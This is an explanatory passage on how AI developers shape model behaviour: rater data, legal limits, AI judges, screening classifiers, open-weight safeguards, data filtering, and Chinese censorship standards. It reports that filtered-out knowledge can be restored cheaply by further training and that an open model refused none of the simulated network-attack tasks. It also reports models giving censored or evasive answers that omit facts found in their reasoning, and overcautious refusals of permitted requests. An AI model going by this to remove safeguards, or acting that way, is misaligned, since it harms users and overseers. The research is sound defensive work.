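Real groups rarely differ as much as the two in the example. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The team then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's, and models trained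 on liberals' ratings scored 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so a rater's gender or politics is a poor predictor of their ratings.

How the team handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 when the team kept only the answers on which all raters agreed. Majority voting probably discards useful information, because averaging the ratings, which also leaves one label per answer, reduced toxicity by 0.229. The larger number of ratings in the full set might still explain part of the differences. GPT-4o-mini scored the results and matched human experts 85% of the time.

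Developers may not be able to correct a skewed pool afterwards just by prompting the reward model to take a particular group's point of view. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested this on controversial topics, where reward models matched several demographic groups poorly, and found that prompting alone did not fix the mismatch.

Raters also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing. This makes the data more consistent but removes the close cases, where guidance would help a model most.

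Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found the same problem in two public datasets. They compared the scores each person gave to pairs of very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these scores reflect no real preference, because people asked for an opinion will give one even if they have none.

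In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. This could mean that careful people see dangers that careless people miss, but these results alone don't establish it.

But part of the link may be mechanical, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering for consistency produces a better reward model, and this remains untested. A developer that filters this way is also choosing a stricter standard of harm, perhaps without meaning to.

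### Labour law and secrecy clauses

Platforms usually treat raters as independent contractors. According to Silva, they pay by the task, and only if the client approves the work. This gives raters good reason to guess the expected answer. Guessing does little damage to prescriptive data, where the expected answer is what the developer wants, but it spoils descriptive data because the developer mistakes its own opinion for the public's. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union CWA, US data workers also describe time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics, both of which encourage guessing.

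In many countries, the more closely a company directs someone's work, the stronger that person's claim to be an employee with a minimum wage and paid leave. Long guidelines and monitoring software are signs of control, so the methods that make prescriptive data reliable also make it harder to defend classifying raters as contractors. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, presumes employment where the facts point to control. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. A platform whose software drops raters for disagreeing too often with the majority would have to have a person make that decision, which might keep a few more dissenters' ratings in the data.

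So far, much of the legal pressure has fallen on the vendors. Google and Meta have responded to workers' lawsuits by saying that the vendors are the responsible employers. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, a year after raters on the project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google gave efficiency as the reason, and the timing does not prove that the pay rise was the cause. Still, a developer with several vendors can respond to a labour dispute by moving the work to another vendor, without changing how it trains the model.

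Privacy law protects raters too. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. noyb alleges that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while freelancers worked (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). It also challenges biometric identity checks. No regulator has found wrongdoing. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*).

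Scale AI could drop advertising trackers without harming the data, but dropping identity checks could make the data less accurate. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European rater accounts, including accounts on Outlier. If someone outside Germany buys a German rater's account, the dataset labels the buyer's opinions as German. A vendor that promises a representative panel therefore needs some proof of identity, and privacy law limits how the vendor can collect it.

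Secrecy clauses hide most of this from the public. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Amazon's cloud marketplace screens data vendors for security and for whether their staff sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no sign that it screens for working conditions. Secrecy protects a developer's plans, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who rated a model. It keeps raters like Katya from knowing who the model's users are, so they cannot take those users into account.

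### Conversations, copyright and rivals' outputs

Users' conversations are an attractive alternative to hired raters. They show what people really ask, and a thumbs-down gives the developer a preference label without paying a rater. These labels are not always good, however. OpenAI concluded that a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for training on personal data, usually consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the user's interests. In June 2024 noyb filed 11 complaints against Meta's plan to train on European users' data, and Meta paused the plan for the rest of the year, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Meta began the training in May 2025 after a German court declined to stop it.

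Developers have responded mainly by adding privacy settings and excluding some data from training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and since 2025 Anthropic has asked consumers to choose whether it may train on their chats. Each exclusion skews the data, which include few conversations from hospitals and law firms but many from consumers who never changed the setting. People can also ask a company to delete their data, which is easy in a database but very hard once a model has been trained on it. Keeping the same conversations for safety monitoring raises separate questions. Buying data from a vendor does not remove the privacy problem either. Eastern Eye reports that some Outlier contractors had to scrape social media.

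Copyright matters more for written examples than for ratings, because a click on the better answer contains hardly any expression to protect. The American case of *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* shows how hired experts can expose a developer to copyright claims. Ross, a legal search start-up, bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor whose lawyers had written legal questions with good and bad answers. They had worked from summaries in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In February 2025 a judge ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in more than 2,000 of those summaries and that fair use did not excuse it. Ross appealed. A developer that wants to avoid such claims has to control what its writers consult as well as what they submit, which is another reason to monitor their screens.

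Contracts also limit how developers can use other companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict customers from using their services to develop competing models. A preference label from a rival's model is an output, so a start-up that has GPT grade its chatbot's answers and trains on the grades may breach the terms. A freelancer who pastes in ChatGPT's answers without telling the developer can cause the same breach. These terms bind only those who accept them, and enforcement depends on detecting the use. Still, they give cautious developers a reason to use their own models or open-weight ones with permissive licences. DeepSeek, for example, explicitly allows others to train on the outputs of R1, which it released in 2025.

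### What AI judges solve

These limits make it attractive to replace raters with an AI judge. A developer that uses its own judge model avoids the risk of wage claims from raters and leaks from freelancers, and doesn't have to follow a rival's terms. AI judges are also cheap and consistent. *TaP* (2025) compared annotators on 300 samples and found that agreement between humans approached 80%, while agreement between models was consistently above 90%. Agreement between humans and models reached 90% in the best case.

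An AI judge's consistency helps in prescriptive work, where the aim is to apply one rule the same way every time, but the judge can also be consistently wrong. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which superficial features, especially apologetic wording, flipped AI judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. A model trained against such a judge could learn to apologise rather than to be safe. Human raters have biases too, but they are less likely to all share the same one.

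*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling with a reference set of human judgements. AI judges that could consult relevant human-labelled examples matched the reference set best, ahead of AI alone and humans alone. The result suggests that a few careful people could set the standard and models could apply it at scale. That fits the market for $400-an-hour lawyers, since a developer that needs fewer judgements can pay more for each.

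AI judges are much less useful for descriptive work, because they have no population to represent. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' labels with those of human raters from different backgrounds. When the researchers built the models' profiles on three other datasets, the labels were consistently closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa, though no developer chose whose labels the models would resemble.

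Constitutional AI gives developers more deliberate control, because they can edit the principles that the judge model applies. Coyne points out that the principles express the designers' preferences, while the judge model's interpretation of them draws on its pretraining data. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group writes the principles. This gives the public a say in them, though their meaning in each case still depends on the judge model.

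In the shoplifting example, an AI judge would also choose the refusal some fraction of the time. That fraction would depend on the text and earlier ratings used to build the judge, and a developer could not trace it to a 70/30 or 30/70 split in hiring records. To find out whose views the judge's choices matched, the developer would have to hire a panel of people and compare their choices with the judge's.

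## Serving systems, usage logs and open weights

A developer finishes preference training before a model's users arrive, and what it can do afterward depends on who runs the model. OpenAI and Anthropic serve their own models over the internet. They also sell through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, and some business customers sign contracts under which nobody records their conversations. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them without Moonshot's involvement.

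### What a developer can still control

A developer that serves its own model can screen each request and answer, check who its customers are, search past conversations for misuse, and change or withdraw the model. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because no customer had a copy. A developer can also change access for specific groups. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). In December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

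When a cloud provider resells a developer's model, the provider holds the customer accounts and the traffic. Amazon promises customers of Bedrock, its service for other companies' models, that the developers cannot see their prompts or the models' answers. Microsoft runs its own filters and abuse monitoring on the OpenAI models it sells. The refusals a developer trained into a model still work on these services, and the developer's classifiers can too if the provider agrees to run them. But the developer may hear of misuse only if the provider reports it, and someone banned from one service can try another.

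Under a no-retention contract, the company running the model discards prompts and answers once the model has replied. A screening classifier still works, because it needs the text only while the model is writing. The company can also keep the classifier's results without the text. It can then see that an account is flagged often, but it can't check whether the flags were correct.

Open weights leave the developer with the least control. Users can delete a classifier, because it is separate software, and can usually undo trained refusals with a little further training. Some open models refuse little even when unmodified. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber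 operations. The American closed models in the comparison have system-level safeguards in their public versions, and the testers had to switch these off to measure what the models could do.

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Cloud resale | No-retention contract | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until a user trains them away |
| Screening classifier | Yes | If the provider runs it | Yes | Only if the host chooses to add one |
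| Account checks | Yes | By the provider | Yes | No |
| Review of past conversations | Yes | By the provider, if it keeps them | No | No |
| Withdrawal or repair | Yes | Through the provider | Yes | No, because copies remain |
| Removal of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until a user trains the knowledge back in |

The EU's AI Act waives some documentation duties for open models but not its duties on systemic risk. A provider of a powerful open model must therefore reduce those risks mainly before publication.

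### The cost of screening every answer

A screening classifier is usually a second model, and the developer pays to run it on every exchange, though nearly all are harmless. Anthropic calls its versions constitutional classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test on 5,000 real conversations in which the first generation raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

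In the latest published figures, from January 2026, screening requires about 1% extra computing and the refusal rate is 0.05%. For a service that spends $100 million a year running its model, screening would cost about $1 million a year instead of $23.7 million.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reached these figures in three steps. They first replaced separate checks on the request and the answer with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without its question. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it to reduce compute, and later replaced that smaller classifier with one that needed even less.

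| Design | Computing (old design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

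The saving from such a cascade is easy to work out. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive check costs c₂, and the cheap check passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

In the two-classifier cascade, the cheap model cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the expensive model on all traffic. The cheap model can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check. The rest of the fall from 150 to 27.8 came from a more efficient expensive model.

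The probe in the final design is a simple formula applied to activations, the internal numbers that the main model computes anyway as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and forwarded 5.5% of the traffic, which brings the average compute down to about 0.055. That is nearly eight times lower than 0.43, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

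The new design accounts for only part of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues tuned their version of the old design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The 0.05% also includes deserved refusals, so the share of traffic refused by mistake may be lower.

The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours, but at the old design's rate they would have found only about four. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all eight of the test's forbidden questions.

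These figures cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and each new content rule could add to the cost. If a developer added four more subjects, and a different 5.5% of traffic went to an equally expensive classifier for each, f would rise to 27.5% and the cost would be five times as high. Detecting users in distress would probably require sending an even larger share of traffic to a classifier, because sadness is common in ordinary conversation.

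How a model is sold also affects the cost of screening it. A probe can run only inside the software that serves the model, so a cloud provider would have to build it into its own systems. A business that wants to screen the model from outside has to pay for a complete classifier.

### Misuse monitoring against privacy

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a person who spreads a harmful project over several weeks or accounts. Investigators find such patterns by comparing past conversations, so the developer has to store them.

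Privacy law limits the usage logs a company can keep. Under the GDPR, a company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and must delete the data when that need ends. Preventing misuse can be a valid purpose, but the company still has to justify how much text it keeps and for how long. One compromise is to delete most conversations after a few weeks and keep flagged ones longer. But if investigators learn of a new kind of misuse six months later, the early examples have probably been deleted because they weren't flagged at the time.

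Business customers such as law firms and hospitals owe confidentiality to their clients or patients, and may breach it if a developer's staff read their conversations. Developers therefore offer no-retention terms to customers they have approved. The developer then relies on checking the customer at the start instead of monitoring its use. This is reasonable for a hospital, but offers little protection if someone later steals the hospital's login.

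In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those of chats that users had deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. OpenAI had promised to delete these conversations and objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or businesses with no-retention contracts.

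OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from accounts the publishers had identified. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

The extra logs probably did little for safety, because OpenAI said it stored them separately and let only a small legal and security team open them, to meet legal obligations. But the court order showed customers that a company may be unable to keep a promise to delete their data, and that a court cannot obtain text the company never stored. Customers with confidential information now have a stronger reason to ask for no-retention terms, and the conversations of those who get them are unavailable for later misuse reviews.

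### Kimi K3.1 Pro: changing the training because of the release

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights. Moonshot could not rely on classifiers or account checks after publication, so it changed the model's training instead. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

As that training grew, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data, which a model sees between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

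Moonshot then compared versions of the model on an in-house test of exploiting real, recently disclosed security flaws. A version trained without removing the data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, while K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Developers seldom publish such a comparison, which isolates the effect of the removed data much better than comparing two different models would.

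Removing the data had a modest effect. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Percentage points can understate a change near the top of a scale. The odds of solving a task were about 0.5 to 1 for K3, 9.5 to 1 for the uncut version and 4.3 to 1 for the released one. Training multiplied the odds by 19, and data removal then cut them by more than half.

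This is probably because exploiting a flaw takes the same skills as fixing one, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing a guess about how it fails. A model can learn these skills from ordinary programming tasks. Removing data should work better against specialised facts, which a model can hardly infer from other material.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It says it does not want open weights to advance what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that closed models released at least three months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. It also reports that the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above the 85.7% of DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash to below it. Moonshot adds that open models help defenders, for instance in checking old code. A standard based on other models loosens whenever a competitor releases a stronger one, so it limits Moonshot's lead without setting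 a maximum level of danger.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). AISI then tested the model on simulated company networks and announced on 8 December that it had performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic released in June (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, but these are too few attempts to rank the models. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. The networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-defended company.

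Two models of similar ability ended up with very different safeguards. Anthropic can still monitor how customers use Mythos 5 and revoke their access. Moonshot finished its main safeguard before anyone downloaded its model. A proposed ban on Chinese models in US federal work would not change the copies already in circulation.

### How long data removal lasts

Moonshot's figures apply to the model as released, but anyone who downloads it can train it further. The value of removing data therefore depends on how much training it takes to restore the knowledge.

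*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gave the first strong evidence that removal can last. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on potentially dangerous biology. Their filter was also a cascade, in which a keyword list approved more than 90% of the documents and a small classifier could check the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of this kind of text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

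Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run of ten thousand steps costs about $50. That assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it, which may be harder than paying for the run. The researchers also tested models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

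Size seems to help, since in the same tests a model 20 times larger needed roughly 50 times as much computing to recover. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent was about 1/30. They also found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse it.

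The explanation for this resistance is disputed. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the models from *Deep Ignorance* in mathematically equivalent forms and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and trained a model to do badly on medical text at intervals during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, restoring its medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much data as after filtering alone.

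These results may not apply to K3.1 Pro. The experiments changed pretraining, while Moonshot made its cuts at later stages, so the missing skills may be easier to restore. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the largest model in these experiments, so training it further takes far more hardware.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A developer that serves its own model can restrict what the tool returns, but with open weights, whoever runs the model decides what it can search.

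## Technical standards: pass marks in China, process rules in Europe

When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it decided how much hacking skill was acceptable by comparing the model with its rivals. Statutes rarely give developers a more definite limit. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and China's rules on generative AI forbid content "harming the nation's image". An engineer can't test for either requirement until someone decides which questions to ask the model, how many, and how many bad answers to tolerate. Legislators usually leave those decisions to committees of specialists, who write technical standards and can revise them without changing the law.

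In China, a standards committee has set pass marks for a model's output. European committees are writing rules for how a company should manage risk, and they let the company set most of the numerical thresholds.

### The Chinese tests

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch.

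TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the tests and first published them in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Most reappear in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect in November 2025.

Both texts list 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, ranging from inciting subversion to pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate answers and useless answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

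A developer starts by checking its training data. It samples each website or dataset before and after collecting from it, and may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters all the data and checks the result. People read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and software scans at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean. The minimum for human review stays at 4,000 items however large the corpus is, but the software would have to scan more than a trillion tokens for a corpus as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

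The 2025 standard also regulates the labelling described earlier. Developers must train annotators in the relevant law, test them, and have different people label and review the same task. A reviewer must approve every safety label. Reviewers may check only a sample of the other labels, but if that sample contains illegal content, the developer must discard the whole batch. The 2024 text also required developers to give annotators "adequate and reasonable time" for each task. The 2025 standard omits this requirement, although hurried annotators are more likely to guess.

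Next, the developer builds its testing tools. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so the developer chooses most of the list. It also needs three banks of questions, which it should update monthly:

- at least 2,000 questions that might provoke a bad answer, covering all 31 risks;
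- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the values and discrimination risks;
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs".

Because of the third bank, a model has to answer many questions about China without producing any of the listed content, so it can't pass by refusing them all.

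The table gives the main pass marks, which are the same in both texts. The last column shows how good a model or dataset must really be to have a 95% chance of passing with the smallest permitted sample.

| What the developer tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark | True rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 96.5% |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 91.4% |
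| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 96.6% |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 3.4% or less |

The gap between the last two columns comes from luck in the draw. Suppose a model would refuse a share p of all the questions it should refuse. It passes if it answers no more than 15 of the 300 in the sample, so its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(300, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(300 − k), summed over k = 0 to 15

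Here k is the number of forbidden questions that the model answers, and C(300, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 300. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% passes 57% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model must have a true refusal rate of 96.6%.

The developer also has to pass the test on permitted questions. If the two results are independent, a model whose true refusal rates exactly equal the pass marks passes both tests 32% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing both, it must refuse about 96.9% of forbidden questions and no more than about 3.1% of permitted ones. A larger sample reduces the margin needed. With 1,000 forbidden questions, a true refusal rate of 96.0% gives a 95% chance of passing that test. These figures assume that the questions come from a very large pool. Chance affects the results less if a developer draws 300 questions from a bank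 of only 500.

Neither text forbids a second draw after a failed one, and a model with a true rate of 95% would pass at least one of three draws 92% of the time. Repeating the draw helps little if an official later tests the model with different questions, so a developer that expects an inspection has good reason to train the model to score well above the pass mark.

### Filing with the regulator

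The 2024 document requires developers to submit an assessment report when they file. The report must state, with evidence, whether the service meets each provision, fails it or falls outside it. A developer may use a different method if it proves that the method is equally safe. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality must sign the report. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model must choose one that has already completed filing. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed the process in 2024. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports a total of 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025.

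The pass marks have formally become less binding. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, and the 2025 version moves the refusal marks to an appendix "for reference", though the 90% mark for acceptable answers is still in the main text. Developers still have a strong reason to meet the marks, because the filing requirement means they need the regulator's cooperation to launch.

The CAC also intervenes after launch. It ran a campaign against AI misuse from April to July 2025 and reported that BaiChuan, a model developer, had stopped using questionable data sources, and that 360 and DeepInsight had improved the models they use to block political and pornographic content. This is unusually direct evidence that a regulator changed developers' procedures, but the CAC has an interest in showing that its campaign worked.

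The standard applies the 90% mark to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. Developers therefore have to meet it by cleaning the training data or training the model to behave differently, because a filter that deletes bad answers doesn't change the direct output. Providers must still screen users' inputs with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and suspend people who persistently enter illegal content. The 2024 text set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets providers choose and publish their own.

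### What Chinese models refuse and change

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

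Some models also gave false or evasive answers. Pan and Xu judged about 22% of DeepSeek's responses completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Such an answer is more misleading than a refusal, because a user who gets a refusal can at least tell that something is missing.

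These differences could come from the training data instead of the rules. Decades of censorship have removed accounts of many events from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it may never have read about them. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a similar effect in two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which gave answers closer to Beijing's line when researchers used Chinese instead of English. To check this explanation, Pan and Xu also asked their questions in English. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese models and the others. On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models behaved much more like the others. This pattern fits deliberate restriction better than missing data or weak technology.

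The timing also suggests that regulation may have contributed to the refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But this is a single model with academic origins, and most of the models in the study date from 2023. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

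In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a better-controlled design, giving ten models the same political request and changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, which general caution about politics would not explain.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request criticised the government and whether it would help people organise. Organising affected refusals more. The Chinese models often refused to help with peaceful rallies in support of the government, although peaceful support for the state is not among the standard's 31 risks. Developers could be avoiding anything near a forbidden subject, because a regulator is more likely to punish a missed violation than an unnecessary refusal. The 5% limit on wrong refusals does little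 to correct this when developers write the permitted questions themselves. For example, DeepSeek refused a question from Pan and Xu about visiting one section of the Great Wall, a topic developers are unlikely to include in those questions.

True statements can trigger restrictions as well. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims from state propaganda. As a control, it also requested posts about harmless political claims and about well-founded claims critical of China. All the Chinese models except Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied less often with the critical claims, by 55 to 78 percentage points. Part of this drop came from outside the models, as Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 such prompts before Kimi K3 could answer them.

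### Trained behaviour or hosted filter

Testing a Chinese model through its developer's service means testing the model and the filters together. The form of a refusal can hint at which of them produced it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned sentences and refusals in the model's own words. An error message suggests a filter, and a refusal in the model's own words suggests training. Canned sentences are harder to interpret, because DeepSeek's R1 produces one even when someone runs a private copy outside the developer's service.

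Researchers can separate the two by accessing the same model through a different service. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about company reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own service but answered all of them through an intermediary. Most of the questions were about ordinary financial facts such as revenue or cash flow, so a model trained to avoid politics would have had little reason to refuse them.

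Hosted filters can be quite narrow. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a search of the opening paragraphs of 1,024 random Wikipedia articles, which found three that triggered the filters of Moonshot or Z.ai. They were about a Taiwanese class of warship, a purged intellectual and a detained Hong Kong activist. The activist's paragraph also mentioned a prostitution charge, which might have triggered a filter for sexual content.

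Filters also block text about people whom Beijing officially honours. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how well models gather information, Alibaba Cloud's filter blocked every attempt to read about the former Chinese leaders Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang or Li Peng. About 98% of the filter's blocks were in a single group of articles on Chinese history. A keyword filter would produce this result, because it matches names regardless of context.

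The best evidence that R1 was trained to restrict its answers comes from its published weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran the model outside DeepSeek's app, which has its own filters, so any restriction they found must have been in the weights. They wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. On 86 of the subjects, R1 refused or gave a stock pro-government answer more than 90% of the time.

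They also collected about 10,000 prompts that R1 censored but several American models did not consider harmful. R1 gave a stock answer to 97.3% of them and openly refused only 2.7%. On Taiwan, for example, it gave the official position without reasoning first. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which DeepSeek's final answers left out facts that appeared in its reasoning.

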